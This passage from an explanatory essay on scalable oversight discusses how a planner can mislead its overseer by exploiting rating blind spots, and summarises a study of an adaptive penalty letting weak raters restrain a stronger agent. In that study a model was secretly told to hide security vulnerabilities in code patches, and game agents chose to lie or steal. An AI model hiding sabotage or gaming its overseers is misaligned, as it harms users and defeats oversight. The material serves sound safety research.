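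A planner can mislead its overseer without trying to. A reader of Christiano's work pointed out that training can favour an innocent line of thought because it happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. If she tends to approve anything called "calibration", for example, training will encourage the planner to think of its steps as calibration, and a helper that watches its reasoning for deceit will find none. Another participant replied that training changes a model gradually, so an overseer aided by earlier versions could find out when such a habit began and retrain from just before that point. The same participant said that how she would recognize the habit was still a very open question.

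### Falling back on a safe step

When the overseer and her helpers are unsure, the planner can interrupt them to ask for more guidance, or it can take a step that everyone knows is safe. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, automated the second option. Their method lets several weak raters restrain a stronger agent, and it adjusts the weight given to the raters' concerns as results come in.

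The agent gives each possible step a score U, and one of the steps is a safe default. Each rater scores all the steps. The method then calculates a penalty for each step by adding up how far every rater's score for it differs from the same rater's score for the default:

Δ(a) = |q₁(a) − q₁(default)| + … + |q_N(a) − q_N(default)|.

The planner chooses the step a with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where a higher λ makes the planner more cautious. At λ = 0 it ignores the raters, and if λ is large enough it always takes the default.

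Suppose the catalyst project's default is to repeat the measurement, and an outcome-directed planner scores the three steps by the success it expects.

| Step | Planner's score | Scores from three raters | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeat the measurement (default) | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 |
| B: test the cell for a leak | 0.6 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C: use an easier activity test | 1.0 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 1.0 |

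The project chooses the easier test when λ is below about 0.44 and the leak test when λ is between 0.44 and 1. When λ is 1 or more, it repeats the measurement.

The penalty measures how much better or worse than the default the raters consider a step, rather than how much they disagree with each other. Two raters who disagree about everything else add no penalty if neither sees a difference between the step and the default. A step that all the raters consider much better than the default gets a large penalty, just as a much worse one would. Overman and Bayati took this feature from an older method for avoiding side effects. It makes sense for restraining an agent that nobody trusts, but it would work against a project that wants its raters to recognize unusually good ideas.

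Nobody has to guess the right λ in advance. After each step, the laboratory observes a loss ℓ, which is 1 if the step was bad and 0 if it wasn't, and updates

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the share of bad steps it will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a bad step raises λ by 0.095 and a good one lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 good steps to undo the caution that follows one bad step.

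Overman and Bayati prove that over n steps the average loss is at most

α + [ (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ] / n,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is the level at which the project always takes the default. The reason is fairly simple. Above λ̄ no bad steps happen, so λ can only fall, and a single update can't carry it more than η past that level. Every bad step pushes λ up, so too many of them would push it higher than it can go. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it requires a default that is always harmless, and at least one rater must score every other step differently from the default.

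The guarantee is weak for short projects. If λ̄ is 1 and λ starts at 0, the numbers above give a limit of 0.05 + 11/n. Up to 97% of steps can therefore be bad in a project of twelve steps, 16% in one of a hundred and about 6% in one of a thousand. If the laboratory learns of each loss up to five steps late, the limit rises by 5/n.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The quickest patch never contained a planted vulnerability and served as the default. Ten separate runs of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored the patches after seeing only four random files from the program.

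| Setting | Selected patches with a planted vulnerability | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Tolerate 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Tolerate 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Tolerate 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Ignore the raters | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to the chosen limit, but the raters seem to have contributed little beyond that. Based on the first and last rows, a laboratory that used the most thorough patch on a random 9% of the problems and the default on the rest could expect about 5% of its patches to carry a vulnerability and 13.5% of its problems to be solved. The method solved 14.3%, or two or three more problems out of 300. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the controller can hold a rate steady, but much weaker evidence that these raters could tell a safe patch from a dangerous one.

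The controller adapted well when the share of sabotaged thorough patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, staying within about two percentage points of its target. A majority vote with an adjustable threshold went far over its target.

They also tried the method on text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. In one game, an unrestrained agent chose avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, violations fell to 12.7% and the reward was about the same, at 55.5. A target of 5% reduced violations to 6.2%, but the reward fell to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 for always choosing the safest option. Separate runs of the agent's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, counted the violations, so these rates depend on its judgement too.

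For the catalyst project, this method would help most if the raters are inattentive or erratic and make different mistakes. If they all like quick tests, the easier test's penalty might be 0.1 instead of 1.0, and λ would have to reach 5 to block it, at which point the leak test would lose to the default as well. So a shared blind spot makes the project too cautious, provided that somebody eventually notices the bad steps. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that prompt, reliable information about losses is often unavailable, and that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. If a laboratory has one irreplaceable cell, raising λ after the cell cracks is too late.

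### Learning from results without rewarding them

The controller uses a bad result to make later choices more cautious, but not to train the planner. An overseer can learn from results in a similar way, as long as she keeps three uses of them separate.

The overseer can look at the project's present state before rating the next step. If the pressure fell in week three, she should know that when she considers a repair in week four. The rating given to the leak test before anyone ran it does not change.

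The overseer can also compare her past ratings with what happened, to learn where she tends to go wrong. She uses what she learns to rate future proposals and leaves the old ratings unchanged.

Or the overseer can re-score past steps, such as raising the leak test's score from seven to ten because it found a leak, and then train the planner on the new score. This directly restores outcome training, including credit for effects she never noticed. Christiano, writing about reward design, allowed a limited form of re-scoring in which the overseer sees an action's short-term consequences before scoring it, but MONA rules this out.

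#### Auditing the catalyst ratings

Suppose that after six weeks the laboratory audits 30 of its 240 ratings. A second chemist receives each proposal with the project record as it stood that day, and rates it without seeing the first rating or the result. Someone else then checks the workers' raw logs to confirm that they did what the record claims, a check that Mitchell and colleagues recommend for agents' own summaries. Only then does the laboratory compare the ratings with the results. Four of the steps look like this:

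| Step | First rating | Second rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the cell for a leak | 7 | 8 | Found a leak |
| Try gas from a third supplier | 7 | 7 | Found nothing |
| Shorten the activity run | 8 | 4 | More samples passed |
| Replace a worn valve | 4 | 4 | Readings became much steadier |

The gas test was a reasonable bet that failed, so the overseer has nothing to correct. The shorter run seemed to succeed, but the second chemist had rightly marked it down because a short run can't detect a slow loss of activity. If the laboratory had judged the ratings by results alone, it would have praised the worst one. Both chemists underrated the valve, which suggests they lack some knowledge about the equipment that an engineer could supply.

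Suppose the first overseer rated time-saving steps 2.5 points higher than the second chemist did across the sample, and agreed with her on the rest. The overseer can correct this bias by requiring any future proposal to change the activity test to state what the new test would miss. At 15 minutes a proposal, the second set of ratings takes seven and a half hours. The audit addresses ignorance and consistent bias, but two chemists with the same training may make the same mistake, as these two did over the valve.

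#### When a lesson brings the outcome back

The laboratory could instead have concluded from the same audit that steps which shorten the run have worked well. If the overseer believes that, she will rate the next such proposal highly, and MONA will reinforce it. The pass rate will then have changed what she approves, so the planner learns to do what raised it, even though no later reward has been passed back to an earlier step.

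Christiano discussed this problem with a reader who had assumed that an overseer would approve an action only if she could foresee its good consequences herself. The reader asked why she couldn't give a low rating to anything she didn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer who rejected them all would limit what her system could do. Better helpers might not solve the problem, because stronger planners would find actions that work for even more complicated reasons.

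He therefore thought she needed reasoning such as "stuff like X has had good consequences in the past". But he acknowledged that if she uses it, the risks of hindsight can appear even in an approval-directed system that never shows her a step's results before she rates it.

The reader pointed out that this can happen to a person working without an AI system. Suppose someone protecting a computer network tries several defences and keeps any that leave the alarm silent. One of these may have stopped the alarm from detecting attacks. This seemed to conflict with Christiano's earlier remark that when people make sophisticated decisions themselves, they understand why those decisions work.

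Learning through the overseer is slower and cruder than training on the final score, but it works on kinds of steps that she can recognize and lets her ask why they succeeded. The catalyst laboratory can accept "steps like this worked" only when someone has tested a reason for it. For example, it could send samples that passed the shorter runs to an outside team for the full-length test, whose result the planner can't influence. If they pass that too, the overseer has some reason to approve short runs. If nobody can explain or independently check a pattern, she can still use it for steps that are easy to undo, and accept that the planner will miss some good steps that are harder to undo.
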